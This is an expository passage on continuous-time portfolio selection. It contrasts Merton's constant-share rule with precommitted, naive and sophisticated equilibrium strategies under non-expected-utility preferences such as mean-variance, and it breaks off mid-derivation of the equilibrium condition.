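# Time-Consistent Investment under Non-Expected Utility in Continuous Time, Compared with Merton's Rule

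## Merton's rule and preferences that depart from expected utility

Portfolio theory in continuous time studies how an investor should divide wealth between safe and risky assets when she can trade at every moment. Merton (1969) derived its best-known result, Merton's rule, in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*. Under this rule, an investor with constant relative risk aversion in a market with unchanging conditions keeps a constant fraction of her wealth in stock, regardless of how rich she is or how many years remain. The rule assumes expected utility, the theory that people rank risky prospects by the probability-weighted average of the utility of their outcomes. Since the 1950s, critics of that theory have presented pairs of choices that many people find natural but that no utility function can reconcile with it. Theorists responded with other ways of ranking risks, collectively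 called non-expected utility.

Unlike Merton's investor, an investor with such preferences may find that the plan that looks best today no longer looks best next year, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency. One answer, which goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955, is to look for an equilibrium strategy, which is roughly a plan that none of the investor's later selves would gain by abandoning for a moment. For many preferences, one can compute this strategy and compare it with Merton's constant share. The comparison requires both investors to face the same market, and Merton's is the simplest one that works.

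### The market

There is one safe asset, which grows at the interest rate r, and one stock. Over a short interval dt the stock's price S changes in proportion by

dS/S = μ dt + σ dB.

Here μ is the expected return per year and B is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Its change over any interval is independent of the past and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance equal to the interval's length. The volatility σ scales these shocks. The expected return grows in proportion to time, but the standard deviation of the shocks grows only with the square root of time, so the shocks are large relative to the expected return over short periods and smaller relative to it over long ones. With μ = 6% and σ = 20%, the expected return over one trading day is about 0.02%, and the shock has a standard deviation of about 1.3%. Over twenty years, the expected returns add up to 120%, and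 the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of 89%.

An investor who keeps a share π of her wealth W in stock, and the rest in the safe asset, sees her wealth move by

dW/W = [r + π(μ − r)] dt + πσ dB.

Merton's investor also consumed along the way, whereas the investor here cares only about her wealth at a fixed terminal date T. For constant relative risk aversion this simplification is harmless, since Merton found that the portfolio decision does not depend on the consumption decision. One composite stock can also represent all the stocks in the market when μ and σ are constant for each of them, because Merton (1971) proved in *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model* that all investors are then content with the same mix of stocks, whatever their utility functions.

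The coefficients r, μ and σ may vary over time, but only along a path that the investor knows from the start. (If they moved at random, she would have a further motive for trading, to hedge against those moves.) Liang, Wang and Xia (2024), in *An Integral Equation in Portfolio Selection with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, write this market in a form that keeps later calculations short. They set r = 0, which amounts to counting wealth in units of the safe asset. They then describe a strategy by its exposure a(t), the volatility of the investor's own wealth, which for one stock is σ times the stock share. The market price of risk, λ = (μ − r)/σ, is the expected excess return per unit of volatility. The wealth equation shrinks to

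dW/W = aλ dt + a dB,

and two totals over the time still to run do most of the work:

- the remaining variance, v(t) = ∫ₜᵀ a(s)² ds
- the remaining reward, y(t) = ∫ₜᵀ a(s)λ(s) ds

With several stocks a and λ become vectors, and the same formulas hold with |a|² and the inner product of a and λ.

If the exposure depends only on time, wealth growth W(T)/W(t) is lognormal, and its logarithm has mean y − v/2 and variance v. Expected gross growth is exp(y). The median is lower by a factor of exp(−v/2) because percentage gains and losses of equal size do not cancel. For example, a rise of 10% and a fall of 10% turn 100 into 99. The strategy affects this distribution only through v and y, which is the most important point for what follows. Two investment schedules with the same v and y lead to the same distribution of final wealth, even if one is cautious early and bold late and the other is the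 reverse. A preference that depends only on that distribution therefore ranks them equally.

### Constant relative risk aversion

An investor with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) has the utility function

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log x when γ = 1.

The number γ > 0 measures her relative risk aversion. It is constant, so her willingness to stake a tenth of her wealth on a given bet does not depend on how rich she is. Utility has no natural unit, so it helps to convert it into a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that she finds exactly as good as the risky wealth. For risky wealth X, it is the amount CE that solves u(CE) = E[u(X)].

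Lognormal wealth makes this easy to compute. If Z is normal with mean m and variance s², the expectation of exp(Z) is exp(m + s²/2). Taking Z to be (1−γ) times the logarithm of wealth growth, the expectation of (W(T)/W(t))^(1−γ) comes out as exp[(1−γ)(y − γv/2)]. Undoing the power gives

CE = W(t) · exp(y − γv/2).

So the investor wants y − γv/2 to be as large as possible. Written out, that is the integral from t to T of aλ − γa²/2. Each date contributes a term of its own, in which no other date's exposure appears, and she can therefore maximise date by date. The derivative λ − γa vanishes at a = λ/γ, and division by σ turns the exposure into a share of wealth:

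π = (μ − r)/(γσ²).

This share is Merton's rule, derived here by comparing only strategies whose exposure the investor fixes in advance. Merton used dynamic programming, which also allows strategies that react to wealth and past prices, and found the same share, "a constant independent of W or t". He explains that under CRRA the investor's attitude to proportional risk does not depend on her wealth, and that with Brownian shocks past prices contain no information about future returns, so she has nothing to react to. The share does not depend on the investment horizon either. Pennacchi's textbook chapter *Continuous-Time Consumption and Portfolio Choice* explains that an investor who can trade continuously in effect faces an endless series of very short and very similar investment problems.

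The running example uses r = 0, μ = 6%, σ = 20% and T = 20 years, so λ = 0.3. An investor with γ = 4 has an optimal exposure of 0.075 and holds 37.5% of her wealth in stock at every date. With γ = 2 the share would be 75%, and with γ = 1 it would be 150%, which means borrowing an amount equal to half her wealth (Merton put no limit on borrowing). The table shows what various constant shares are worth to the γ = 4 investor, who starts with 100.

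| Share in stock | Remaining reward y(0) | Remaining variance v(0) | Expected final wealth | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.032 | 127 | 119 |
| 37.5% | 0.45 | 0.1125 | 157 | 125 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.288 | 205 | 115 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 246 | 100 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0.80 | 332 | 67 |

At twice Merton's share, the investor gets no benefit from the stock market. Her expected final wealth is 246, but she values the prospect no more than the 100 she could have had without risk. Errors closer to the optimum do much less harm. Holding 20% instead of 37.5% lowers her certainty equivalent by about 5% over two decades. When some other preference shifts the share by a few percentage points, the visible change in the portfolio may therefore matter little to her.

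### Constant absolute risk aversion

The other standard case is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with u(x) = −exp(−ηx). This investor's attitude to a gamble over a given number of dollars does not depend on her wealth, so it is natural to track the dollar amount θ that she holds in stock. At r = 0 her wealth moves by dW = θμ dt + θσ dB. If θ depends on time alone, final wealth is normal instead of lognormal, and the certainty equivalent is its mean less η/2 times its variance:

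CE = W(t) + ∫ₜᵀ (θμ − ηθ²σ²/2) ds.

Maximising date by date again gives θ = μ/(ησ²), a constant number of dollars. In the example market an investor with η = 0.04 and wealth of 100 holds 37.5 in stock, just as the CRRA investor with γ = 4 does. If her wealth doubles she still holds 37.5, which is now less than 19% of the total. Merton thought this less plausible as a description of behaviour than a constant share, and most people would probably agree with him. (His own CARA formula has the interest rate in the denominator. His investor lives off her wealth for ever, so an extra dollar of wealth changes her yearly consumption by only r dollars and her aversion to wealth risk is rη. The formula does not carry over to terminal wealth at r = 0.)

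CRRA and CARA utility both belong to the family of utility functions with hyperbolic absolute risk aversion. Merton solved the problem explicitly for the whole family, and proved that it is the only family in his model for which consumption and the dollar holding of stock are both straight-line functions of wealth. The stock holding is proportional to wealth under CRRA and does not depend on wealth under CARA.

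### The independence axiom and Allais's choices

Everything so far has taken expected utility for granted. The case for it comes from a set of axioms about preferences between lotteries, that is, between lists of outcomes with stated probabilities. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, uses a version that Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage published in 1952. The investor must be able to rank all lotteries without running in circles, and her ranking must be continuous in a technical sense. The third axiom, independence, carries the weight. If she finds lottery P at least as good as lottery Q, then for any third lottery R and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1 she must find

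αP + (1−α)R at least as good as αQ + (1−α)R,

and the converse must hold too. The thought behind it is simple. Toss a coin: on tails you receive R whatever you chose, and on heads you receive P or Q, according to your choice. The tails branch is the same either way, so it should not sway you.

A preference satisfies all three axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) for some utility function u. This expression is linear in the probabilities, so the value of a mixture of two lotteries is the same mixture of their values. Non-expected utility preferences are those that no such linear expression can represent.

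The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the axiom in 1952 with two choices. The sums are in millions of francs of the time.

- A: 100 for certain.
- B: 500 with probability 10%, 100 with probability 89%, nothing with probability 1%.

- C: 100 with probability 11%, otherwise nothing.
- D: 500 with probability 10%, otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer A to B, since a fortune for certain seems too good to put at risk, and also prefer D to C, since 10% and 11% feel much the same while 500 is a great deal more than 100. Under expected utility, preferring A to B means

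u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

or, after subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides, 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). Preferring D to C gives the same inequality with the sign reversed. No utility function can satisfy both, however risk-averse.

To see that independence is at fault, let L be a lottery that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. A is then an 11% chance of 100 together with an 89% chance of 100, and B replaces the 11% part by L. C is an 11% chance of 100 together with an 89% chance of nothing, and D again replaces the 11% part by L. Both decisions come down to 100 against L. Only the common 89% differs, and by the axiom that should not matter. (The argument also assumes that people treat a two-stage lottery and its one-stage equivalent as the same thing. One could blame that assumption instead, though most decision theorists have not.)

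Allais's postal and seminar poll of 1952 found violations of expected utility in 46% of cases. Mongin reports that the rate ranged from 27% to 61% in the experiments of the 1970s. The top figure comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their first choice, between a sure 2,400 and a gamble with a top prize of 2,500, 82% of subjects took the sure sum. In the second, 83% took the riskier option, and 61% did both. More recently, however, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and called the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and to reverse when the risky option splits its probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes. Blavatskyy and colleagues also cite a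 laboratory experiment by Huck and Müller with small real payoffs, in which only 6 of 74 subjects violated expected utility in either direction.

This evidence is mixed, but the paradox remains relevant to investment. A reversed paradox still violates the axiom, and lifetime savings are closer in size to Allais's hypothetical fortunes than to the small sums used in laboratories. It is harder to say whether people would stick to their answers with real fortunes. Mongin shows that Allais meant the example normatively, not as a claim about averages. Allais held that a prudent and perfectly rational person could choose A and D, and that the axiom was therefore at fault. An adviser managing a client's money should talk the client out of these choices if they are a mistake, but needs a portfolio that respects them if they express a considered attitude to risk.

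### Preferences without linearity

Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, put the number of alternatives to expected utility "well into double figures". A few of them have well-developed theories of continuous-time investment.

The oldest of these preferences is Harry Markowitz's mean-variance criterion, under which the investor values expected wealth minus a penalty proportional to the variance of wealth. Because variance contains the square of an expectation, the criterion is not linear in probabilities.

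John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility orders outcomes from worst to best and distorts their cumulative probabilities before averaging their utilities. An investor can then give extra weight to the worst or best outcomes without misjudging how likely they are. Hu, Jin and Zhou (2020) worked out equilibrium investment for such an investor in *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time*.

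Betweenness preferences, which Soo Hong Chew and Eddie Dekel introduced in the 1980s, weaken the independence axiom to the requirement that a mixture of two lotteries rank between them. Lotteries over three fixed prizes can be plotted as points in a triangle, with the probability of the worst prize on one axis and that of the best on the other. An expected-utility maximiser's indifference curves in this triangle are parallel straight lines. Under betweenness they are still straight but need not be parallel, which allows Allais's choices. Disappointment aversion, a well-known member of this class, gives extra weight to outcomes below the lottery's own certainty equivalent.

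Under averaged certainty equivalents, an investor who is unsure of her own γ works out the certainty equivalent of her final wealth for each value γ might have and averages the results. Liang and colleagues attribute this preference to Desmettre and Steffensen. Each certainty equivalent is computed from expected utility, but the average, unlike expected utility, is not linear in probabilities.

### What linearity does for a plan

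Liang, Xia and Yuan (2023), in *Dynamic portfolio selection for nonlinear law-dependent preferences*, identify linearity as the property that makes expected utility time-consistent, meaning that an investor who chooses a plan today will still want to follow it later.

Suppose that by year 10 the market may have reached any of several states, state i with probability qᵢ, and that under today's plan the distribution of final wealth from state i onwards is Fᵢ. Seen from today, final wealth has the mixed distribution Σ qᵢFᵢ. If V is the expected utility of a distribution, linearity gives

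V(Σ qᵢFᵢ) = Σ qᵢV(Fᵢ).

Suppose that in one state, say state 3, the investor could switch at year 10 to a better distribution G₃. Including that switch in today's plan would raise today's value by q₃[V(G₃) − V(F₃)], which is positive, so the original plan was not the best one available today. A plan that is best today therefore remains best in every state that has a positive chance of occurring. Dynamic programming relies on this when it solves the problem backwards from T. Under Merton's rule, for example, the investor who recalculates at year 10 finds the same 37.5%.

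Although a CRRA investor's certainty equivalent is not linear in probabilities, it is an increasing function of expected utility, which is. It therefore ranks plans in the same order as expected utility, and the argument still holds. An average of several certainty equivalents with different values of γ, or a mean minus a variance, is not an increasing function of any quantity that is linear in probabilities. Under either criterion, the gain an investor sees today from replacing F₃ by G₃ can depend on her outcomes in the other states. By year 10 those states can no longer occur, and she may judge the switch differently.

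## Why future selves disagree, and what an equilibrium strategy is

Under the mean-variance criterion, a line of algebra is enough to find the source of this change of mind. At date t the investor ranks strategies by

J(t) = Eₜ[W(T)] − (γ/2) Varₜ[W(T)],

where the subscript t means that she uses everything she knows at that date. Wealth is in dollars, so γ here is an aversion to dollar variance, like the CARA investor's η, and not a relative risk aversion. A value of 0.04 is moderate for someone who owns 100. Since sure wealth has no variance, J(t) is already a certainty equivalent in dollars.

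### The variance that only today's self minds

Compare the investor's judgement today with the one she will make at some later date t. Expected wealth causes no conflict, because today's expectation of W(T) is the average of the expectations she may hold at date t. Variances do not average in this way. The law of total variance splits today's variance into two parts:

Var₀[W(T)] = E₀[Varₜ[W(T)]] + Var₀[Eₜ[W(T)]].

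The first part is the average of the variance that she will still face at date t. The second measures how far her expectation of final wealth may move between now and then. Substituting this into the criterion gives

J(0) = E₀[J(t)] − (γ/2) Var₀[Eₜ[W(T)]].

Without the last term, today's investor would want each later self to make J(t) as large as possible, and they would never disagree. Because of that term, she also wants her expectations at date t to be similar whether the market has done well or badly, and she can achieve this by planning to hold less stock after gains and more after losses.

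At date t she no longer has this wish. She knows whether the market rose or fell, and she has no reason to bring her prospects closer to those she would have had if it had gone the other way. The only variance that still matters to her is the variance after date t.

### A quarrel in two periods

A two-period example illustrates the conflict. In each period the stock gains 35% or loses 15% with equal probability, so its return has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 25%. The investor starts with $100, has γ = 0.04, earns no interest, and chooses how many dollars to hold in stock at the start of each period.

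The best plan, judged from today, is to hold 46.4 in the stock in the first period, then 24 in the second if the stock has risen or 56 if it has fallen. Final wealth then has a mean of 108.64 and a variance of 216, so the plan is worth 108.64 − 0.02 × 216 = 104.32.

If the stock rises, holding 24 as planned adds 2.4 to expected wealth and 36 to variance, which is worth 2.4 − 0.72 = 1.68 to the investor at that point. Holding 40 would add 4 to expected wealth and 100 to variance, which is worth 4 − 2 = 2. If the stock falls, the planned holding of 56 is also worth 1.68, and holding 40 is again worth 2. She therefore wants to drop the plan in either case, even though she foresaw both outcomes.

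In 1955 Strotz proposed what he called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those you will carry out. With two periods, the investor can find this plan by reasoning backwards. In the second period she will choose θ to maximise 0.1θ − 0.02 × 0.0625θ², which gives θ = 40 whether she is rich or poor. In the first period she takes that choice as given. The second period will add the same mean and variance whatever she does now, so her first-period problem has the same form as the second and the same solution, 40. Seen from today, this strategy is worth 104, slightly less than the original plan, but she will follow it.

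An investor who does not foresee the disagreement does worse than either. She buys 46.4, expecting to follow the original plan, and then switches to 40. Her expected wealth is again 108.64, but the variance rises to 234.56 and the value falls to 103.95. The large first holding made sense only with the planned reduction after a gain, which she never makes.

### Precommitted, naive and sophisticated investors

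These three ways of behaving come from Strotz. The survey *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) lists them as the precommitter, the "spendthrift" and the "thrift". The precommitter solves the problem once and binds herself to the solution. The spendthrift, now usually called naive, solves it afresh at every moment and acts on the latest answer. The thrift, now called sophisticated, cannot bind her later selves, so she plans around what they will do. In continuous time, the differences between the three can be very large.

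The precommitted investor's strategy follows from asking what an extra dollar in one particular outcome is worth to her today. It raises the mean, but it also changes the variance, by an amount that depends on how far that outcome lies from the mean. Per unit of probability, the net effect on J(0) is γ(c − W(T)), where c = E₀[W(T)] + 1/γ. An extra dollar is valuable in outcomes below c and harmful above it, so she behaves exactly like someone who wants final wealth to land as close as possible to the target c, in the sense of least expected squared distance. At r = 0 this leads to

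θ(t) = (μ/σ²) [W(0) + e^(λ²T)/γ − W(t)].

The first two terms in the bracket add up to the target. In the running example (μ = 6%, σ = 20%, T = 20 years, so λ = 0.3) with W(0) = 100 and γ = 0.04, the target is 251. She holds 1.50 of stock for every dollar by which her wealth falls short of it, so she starts with 227 in stock, 127 of it borrowed. She then cuts her stock holding by 1.50 for every dollar she gains and raises it by the same amount for every dollar she loses. *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation* (Basak and Chabakauri, 2010) reports that most of the earlier literature uses either this strategy or a myopic one.

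The naive investor starts with the same 227. A moment later she solves the problem again, with her current wealth in place of W(0) and the remaining time in place of T. Her wealth then cancels out of the formula, leaving

θ(t) = (μ/σ²) e^(λ²(T−t))/γ.

She never follows through on selling after a gain, because each gain leads her to set a higher target. Her holding shrinks only because the horizon shortens, to 92 after ten years and 37.5 at the end. At every date it equals the precommitted investor's average holding across possible outcomes, but she never makes the sales after gains that made the precommitted plan safe.

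The sophisticated investor holds

θ(t) = μ/(γσ²),

or 37.5 throughout. The reasoning is the same as in two periods. Just before T there is no time left for a later self to offset today's risks, so the holding is 37.5 regardless of wealth. Each earlier self knows that the later ones will not trim their holdings after a gain, and so has no excuse for a larger stake now. Basak and Chabakauri derived this solution by dynamic programming, using the law of total variance to account for the conflict at each step. In the working-paper version, *Dynamic Mean-Variance Asset Allocation*, they also show that it generically differs from the precommitted one. (With a positive interest rate the formula has a further factor e^(−r(T−t)).) It is the same dollar amount that a CARA investor with η = 0.04 holds under Merton's rule, and for a reason that extends well beyond this example.

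| Investor | Stock at the start | Stock after 10 years | Expected final wealth | Standard deviation | Value judged from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 227 | 92 on average, less after gains | 226 | 56 | 163 |
| Naive | 227 | 92 | 226 | 105 | 4 |
| Sophisticated | 37.5 | 37.5 | 145 | 34 | 122.5 |

By the naive investor's own criterion at the start, the strategy she ends up following is worth only 4, when she could have kept her 100 in the safe asset. The exact figures should not be taken too literally, since they assume a long horizon, unlimited borrowing and the possibility of negative final wealth. But the ordering does not depend on these numbers. At any date before T and any level of wealth, the rest of the naive strategy is worth less to the self of that date than the constant 37.5 would be.

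This does not hold for every problem. He and Zhou warn that there is no common standard for comparing the types, since each self has its own criterion. They cite work by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which a sophisticated person with a taste for immediate rewards acts too early and ends up worse off in the long run than a naive one. They treat all three types as descriptions of real people. Some people pay for devices that bind them to a plan, and gamblers in casinos often behave as a naive person would.

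Between the other two types, the table favours precommitment by 163 to 122.5, but only because it uses today's criterion. Suppose that after ten years the precommitted investor has done well and owns 240. She must now hold only 17 in stock, although on her current criterion, with ten years to go, the sophisticated investor's 37.5 would suit her better. Ekeland and Pirvu (2007), in *Investment and Consumption without Commitment*, ask why the first self's view should prevail over that of a later self who has to carry out the old decision and live with its consequences. They add that management decisions are seldom irreversible, so there will usually be chances to undo a plan that has come to look bad. That is a practical point as much as an ethical one. A private investor can sell her shares on any morning, and unless she has a contract or a trustee to stop her, a plan that she will want to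 abandon is not really available to her. (Some theorists reply that a rational person can stick to a plan without any such device.)

### Why an instant is too short

In the two-period example each self controls a whole period, so one can test a strategy by changing one self's choice and leaving the rest alone. The strategy is an equilibrium if no self gains from such a change. If this test were applied literally in continuous time, every strategy would pass, even a bad one, because no self could gain by changing only her own action. Wealth is the accumulated result of holdings over time, so changing the holding at a single instant does not affect it. Huang and Zhou (2018) write in *Strong and Weak Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* that the current self lives at a point in time that "carries no mass".

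Strotz worked in continuous time but left the idea of equilibrium informal. Ivar Ekeland and Ali Lazrak gave the first precise definition in 2006, for a model of economic growth without uncertainty. They let the self at date t form a coalition with her immediate successors, up to date t + ε, and then let ε shrink to zero. Ekeland and Pirvu brought the device into Merton's portfolio problem with its random stock prices. (In their model the inconsistency comes from the way the investor discounts the future and not from her attitude to risk. With CRRA utility it changes how much she consumes, but her share in stock is still Merton's.)

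The test runs as follows. Take a candidate strategy θ̂. At some date t, replace it by another holding θ over the short interval [t, t + ε), and return to θ̂ from t + ε onwards. Write J(t; θ, ε) for the value of the altered strategy to the self at date t and J(t; θ̂) for the value of the original. The candidate is an equilibrium strategy if

lim sup [J(t; θ, ε) − J(t; θ̂)]/ε ≤ 0 as ε shrinks to zero,

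for every date t, every level of wealth and every alternative θ. (The upper limit, lim sup, covers cases in which the ratio does not settle down to one number.) Dividing by ε is essential. The gain itself always vanishes as the interval shrinks, for good deviations and bad ones alike, whereas the ratio measures the gain per unit of time and keeps its sign.

The mean-variance case shows the test at work. Suppose that all later selves hold 37.5 whatever their wealth. A dollar gained during the interval then adds exactly one dollar to final wealth, and its risk simply adds to the risk that comes later. Holding θ instead of θ̂ changes the mean by (θ − θ̂)με and the variance by (θ² − θ̂²)σ²ε. Putting these into the criterion, and using θ̂ = μ/(γσ²), gives a total change of

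−(γσ²/2)(θ − θ̂)² ε.

This is negative for every θ except 37.5. A self who switched to the precommitted investor's opening position of 227 would lose about 29 dollars of value a year, or roughly 11 cents for one trading day.

Most problems are harder than this, because what each self should do depends on what later selves will do. The investor therefore needs a strategy that is the best response to itself. He and Zhou describe the search as a fixed-point problem, in which one guesses a strategy, works out the investor's prospects if all later selves follow it, finds the best action now, and checks whether that action agrees with the guess. The extended Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman system, due to Tomas Björk, Mariana Khapko and Agatha Murgoci, expresses this agreement as a set of equations. It reduces to the ordinary equation of dynamic programming when preferences are time-consistent.

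General proofs that an equilibrium exists are scarce, so most authors find an explicit solution and check it. Most of the proofs that He and Zhou list assume that the decision-maker cannot affect the volatility of the process she controls. Those proofs therefore don't cover an investor, who chooses the volatility of her wealth. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency*, still describe the existence of smooth solutions to the equilibrium equation as an open problem under general assumptions. They approach it indirectly, by rewarding the decision-maker for randomising her actions and then reducing that reward to zero.

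There can also be more than one equilibrium. Ekeland and Pirvu found cases with two when the horizon is infinite. The investor then can't determine her strategy from the theory unless her selves can somehow agree on which equilibrium to play. This problem is much less severe in markets with deterministic coefficients, where, for many preferences over final wealth, provably exactly one equilibrium depends on time alone.

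### What later selves do after a deviation

"Return to θ̂ from t + ε onwards" is ambiguous when the original strategy depends on wealth. Suppose the investor planned to keep 37.5% of her wealth in stock for twenty years, and a brief deviation at the start leaves her one dollar richer than she would have been. It is then unclear whether her later selves invest part of the extra dollar in stock.

A closed-loop strategy is a rule that turns the current date and wealth into an action, and later selves apply it to whatever wealth they find. If a deviation leaves them an extra dollar, they put 37.5 cents of it into stock and keep the proportion there, so with μ = 6% it adds an expected e^0.45 = 1.57 dollars to final wealth. An open-loop strategy lists an action for every date and every course the market might take, without reference to the investor's own wealth. If the list is in dollars, later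 selves hold the same amount of stock as they would have without the extra dollar, which stays in the safe asset and adds only one dollar to final wealth. Because the same deviation has a different payoff under the two kinds of strategy, the equilibrium may differ too.

If the open-loop list is in shares of wealth, however, later selves invest 37.5% of the larger total, just as under the closed-loop rule. The open-loop equilibrium can therefore depend on whether one describes the same portfolio in dollars or in shares of wealth, while the closed-loop equilibrium does not. He and Zhou report an example with a version of mean-variance preferences in which the aversion to variance is inversely proportional to current wealth. The open-loop equilibrium in dollars differs from the closed-loop one, but the open-loop equilibrium in shares agrees with it.

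This is one of their reasons for preferring closed-loop strategies. Another comes from Strotz's problem of dividing a fixed budget over several days. Suppose someone has 100 to spend over three days, and her open-loop plan is to spend 50, 30 and 20. On the first day she takes the later 30 and 20 as given, so she has to spend the remaining 50. By the same argument, any plan that uses up the budget is an open-loop equilibrium, including one that spends everything on the last day. Under a closed-loop rule, such as "spend half of what is left", she can spend more today because her later selves will then spend less, so the equilibrium test can rule out some strategies.

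The choice between closed-loop and open-loop equilibria matters less for much of portfolio theory. When a closed-loop equilibrium does not depend on wealth, a deviation does not change how later selves act, and He and Zhou point out that the equilibrium is then also open-loop. The constant 37.5 dollars has this property when strategies are expressed in dollars. A deterministic equilibrium, in which the share of wealth invested depends only on time, has it when strategies are expressed as shares.

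In *An Integral Equation in Portfolio Selection*, Liang and colleagues use shares of wealth as the control. The self at date t can use everything she knows by then to choose any permitted share, which she keeps until t + ε. Shares are the natural choice for preferences about proportional growth, and dollar amounts for preferences about dollar gains and losses. In *Dynamic portfolio selection for nonlinear law-dependent preferences*, Liang and colleagues give separate proofs for shares and dollars. They remark that others had seldom, if ever, studied the version in shares for time-inconsistent preferences.

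He and Jiang (2021), in *On the Equilibrium Strategies for Time-Inconsistent Problems in Continuous Time*, require the test to hold only at levels of wealth that the investor can reach by following the strategy. They argue that she has no reason to care what she would do in situations that can never arise. With this restriction, a strategy can be an equilibrium for one starting wealth but not for another, as in He and Zhou's example of an investor who maximises the median of her final wealth.

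### Deviations that still pay

The definition can accept a strategy even when the investor would gain by deviating from it, a well-known gap that Björk, Khapko and Murgoci pointed out themselves. Suppose a deviation over an interval of length ε brings a gain of ε². The gain is positive for every ε, so the investor would like to deviate. But the ratio ε²/ε equals ε, which shrinks to zero, so the strategy still counts as an equilibrium. The equilibrium condition has the same weakness as setting a first derivative to zero, which can find a point that is not a maximum.

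Mean-variance investors face just such a temptation. Let a self at date t start from the equilibrium holding of 37.5, but for the length of the interval cut her stock by 1.50 for every dollar gained and add 1.50 for every dollar lost. This is the precommitted strategy in miniature. It works for the same reason as the full version, because the self at date t still regards gains and losses within the interval as open possibilities. To leading order her gain is

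λ⁴ε²/(4γ).

In the example, this gain is about five cents if the interval lasts a year and less than a millionth of a dollar if it lasts one trading day. It is always positive, so strictly speaking the sophisticated investor has a reason to depart from her equilibrium.

Huang and Zhou responded by returning to the direct comparison used in discrete time. They call a strategy a strong equilibrium if, for every date, state and alternative, deviating brings no gain once the interval is short enough. They call a strategy that passes only the first-order test a weak equilibrium. For a simplified system that jumps between finitely many states, they proved that strong equilibria exist under certain conditions. They also gave a two-state example, with non-exponential discounting, of a weak equilibrium from which arbitrarily short deviations bring a gain.

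He and Jiang proved that the mean-variance problem has no strong equilibrium among reasonably smooth strategies if a deviating self may let her holding react to her wealth. The same is true of Ekeland and Pirvu's investment and consumption problem under mild conditions on discounting. If a deviating self must instead choose one dollar amount and keep it until the interval ends, 37.5 is a strong equilibrium, because choosing any other amount causes a loss of exactly (γσ²/2)(θ − θ̂)²ε. Wang (2025), in *Closed-loop strong equilibria for time-inconsistent control problems with higher-order moments*, confirmed this result for constant market coefficients, but showed that it need not hold when the investor cares about the skewness and kurtosis of her wealth as well as its variance.

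The weak test gives the same result whether or not the self may react to wealth later in the interval, because the first-order gain depends only on the holding with which the deviation begins. Reactions affect the gain at order ε², and only the strong test includes terms of that order.

He and Jiang use this observation to define a compromise, the regular equilibrium. Like the strong version, it compares values directly, but it considers only alternatives whose first action differs from the equilibrium's. This excludes the miniature precommitment above, which begins at 37.5, the same action as the equilibrium. Both the mean-variance equilibrium and Ekeland and Pirvu's are regular.

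The regular test leaves out the awkward deviations but still rejects some weak equilibria. He and Jiang give the example of a person with no aversion to risk who divides a random income between consumption and a bequest. For a family of strategies, every deviation has a first-order effect of zero. These strategies are all weak equilibria, but only because the first-order test does not distinguish between actions, and He and Jiang show that they are not regular. For the mean-variance investor, by contrast, any holding other than 37.5 makes her worse off at first order.

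Even so, neither the strong nor the regular version removes the temptation in practice. Both test whether a given alternative loses over short enough intervals, and Wang notes that "short enough" may depend on the alternative. If the self begins at 38 instead of 37.5 and then trades against gains and losses as before, the regular test now applies, and she does lose if the interval is very short. But she gains from the deviation once it lasts longer than about one trading day.

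Two other facts support accepting the weak definition. One is Huang and Zhou's result that, in their setting, the equilibria of a discrete-time problem converge to weak equilibria as the periods become ever shorter. In one example, the limit is not a strong equilibrium. This supports the weak definition because nobody disputes what an equilibrium is in discrete time.

The other is the small size of the gains from short commitments. If every self in the running example could bind herself for one trading day and made the best use of that power, together they would add less than half a cent to the initial value of 122.5 over the whole twenty years. If the investor could bind herself for a year at a time, she would begin each year with 41 in stock and raise the value to 123.5. Only commitments that last for many years bring her close to the precommitted investor's 163.

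## The equilibrium condition as a marginal rate of substitution

To use the equilibrium test, an investor needs a strategy to check. Under the dollar mean-variance criterion, the two-period problem suggested a constant holding. Most preferences give no such hint. But if the investor cares about the distribution of her wealth growth, and the market's coefficients follow a known path, the first-order test yields a formula for the portfolio. The formula has the same form as Merton's rule, with another number in place of γ. *An Integral Equation in Portfolio Selection*, by Liang and colleagues, derives it using little more than the chain rule.

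### From a preference to a function of two numbers

If the investor's exposure a(t) depends only on time, her wealth growth from t to T is lognormal, and the remaining variance v and the remaining reward y determine its whole distribution. Any criterion that depends on this distribution must therefore be a function of v and y, and perhaps of the date:

J(t) = g(t, v(t), y(t)).

For CRRA utility, g is the certainty equivalent per dollar, exp(y − γv/2). An investor who averages the certainty equivalents for γ = 2 and γ = 6 with equal weight has g = ½exp(y − v) + ½exp(y − 3v). Other preferences define g implicitly, as the solution of an equation, which is enough as long as one can compute the slopes of g.

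The reduction requires a criterion that depends on growth from the current date, or on final wealth in proportion to current wealth. It also requires a deterministic strategy, which Liang and colleagues introduce as a natural conjecture. Events before date t don't affect the market after t, and the investor judges growth the same way whether she is rich or poor, so she has no obvious reason to let her shares depend on the past. The restriction applies only to the candidate strategy, not to deviations from it.

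### What a short deviation changes

Let the self at date t replace the planned exposure a by some other exposure k over the interval [t, t + ε), after which her later selves return to the plan. Those selves hold shares that depend only on the date, so the deviation does not affect what they do. The self at t knows the k she has chosen, so growth is still lognormal from her point of view, and g still gives its value. Only the two totals have changed, to first order by

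- (k² − a²)ε for the remaining variance
- (k − a)λε for the remaining reward

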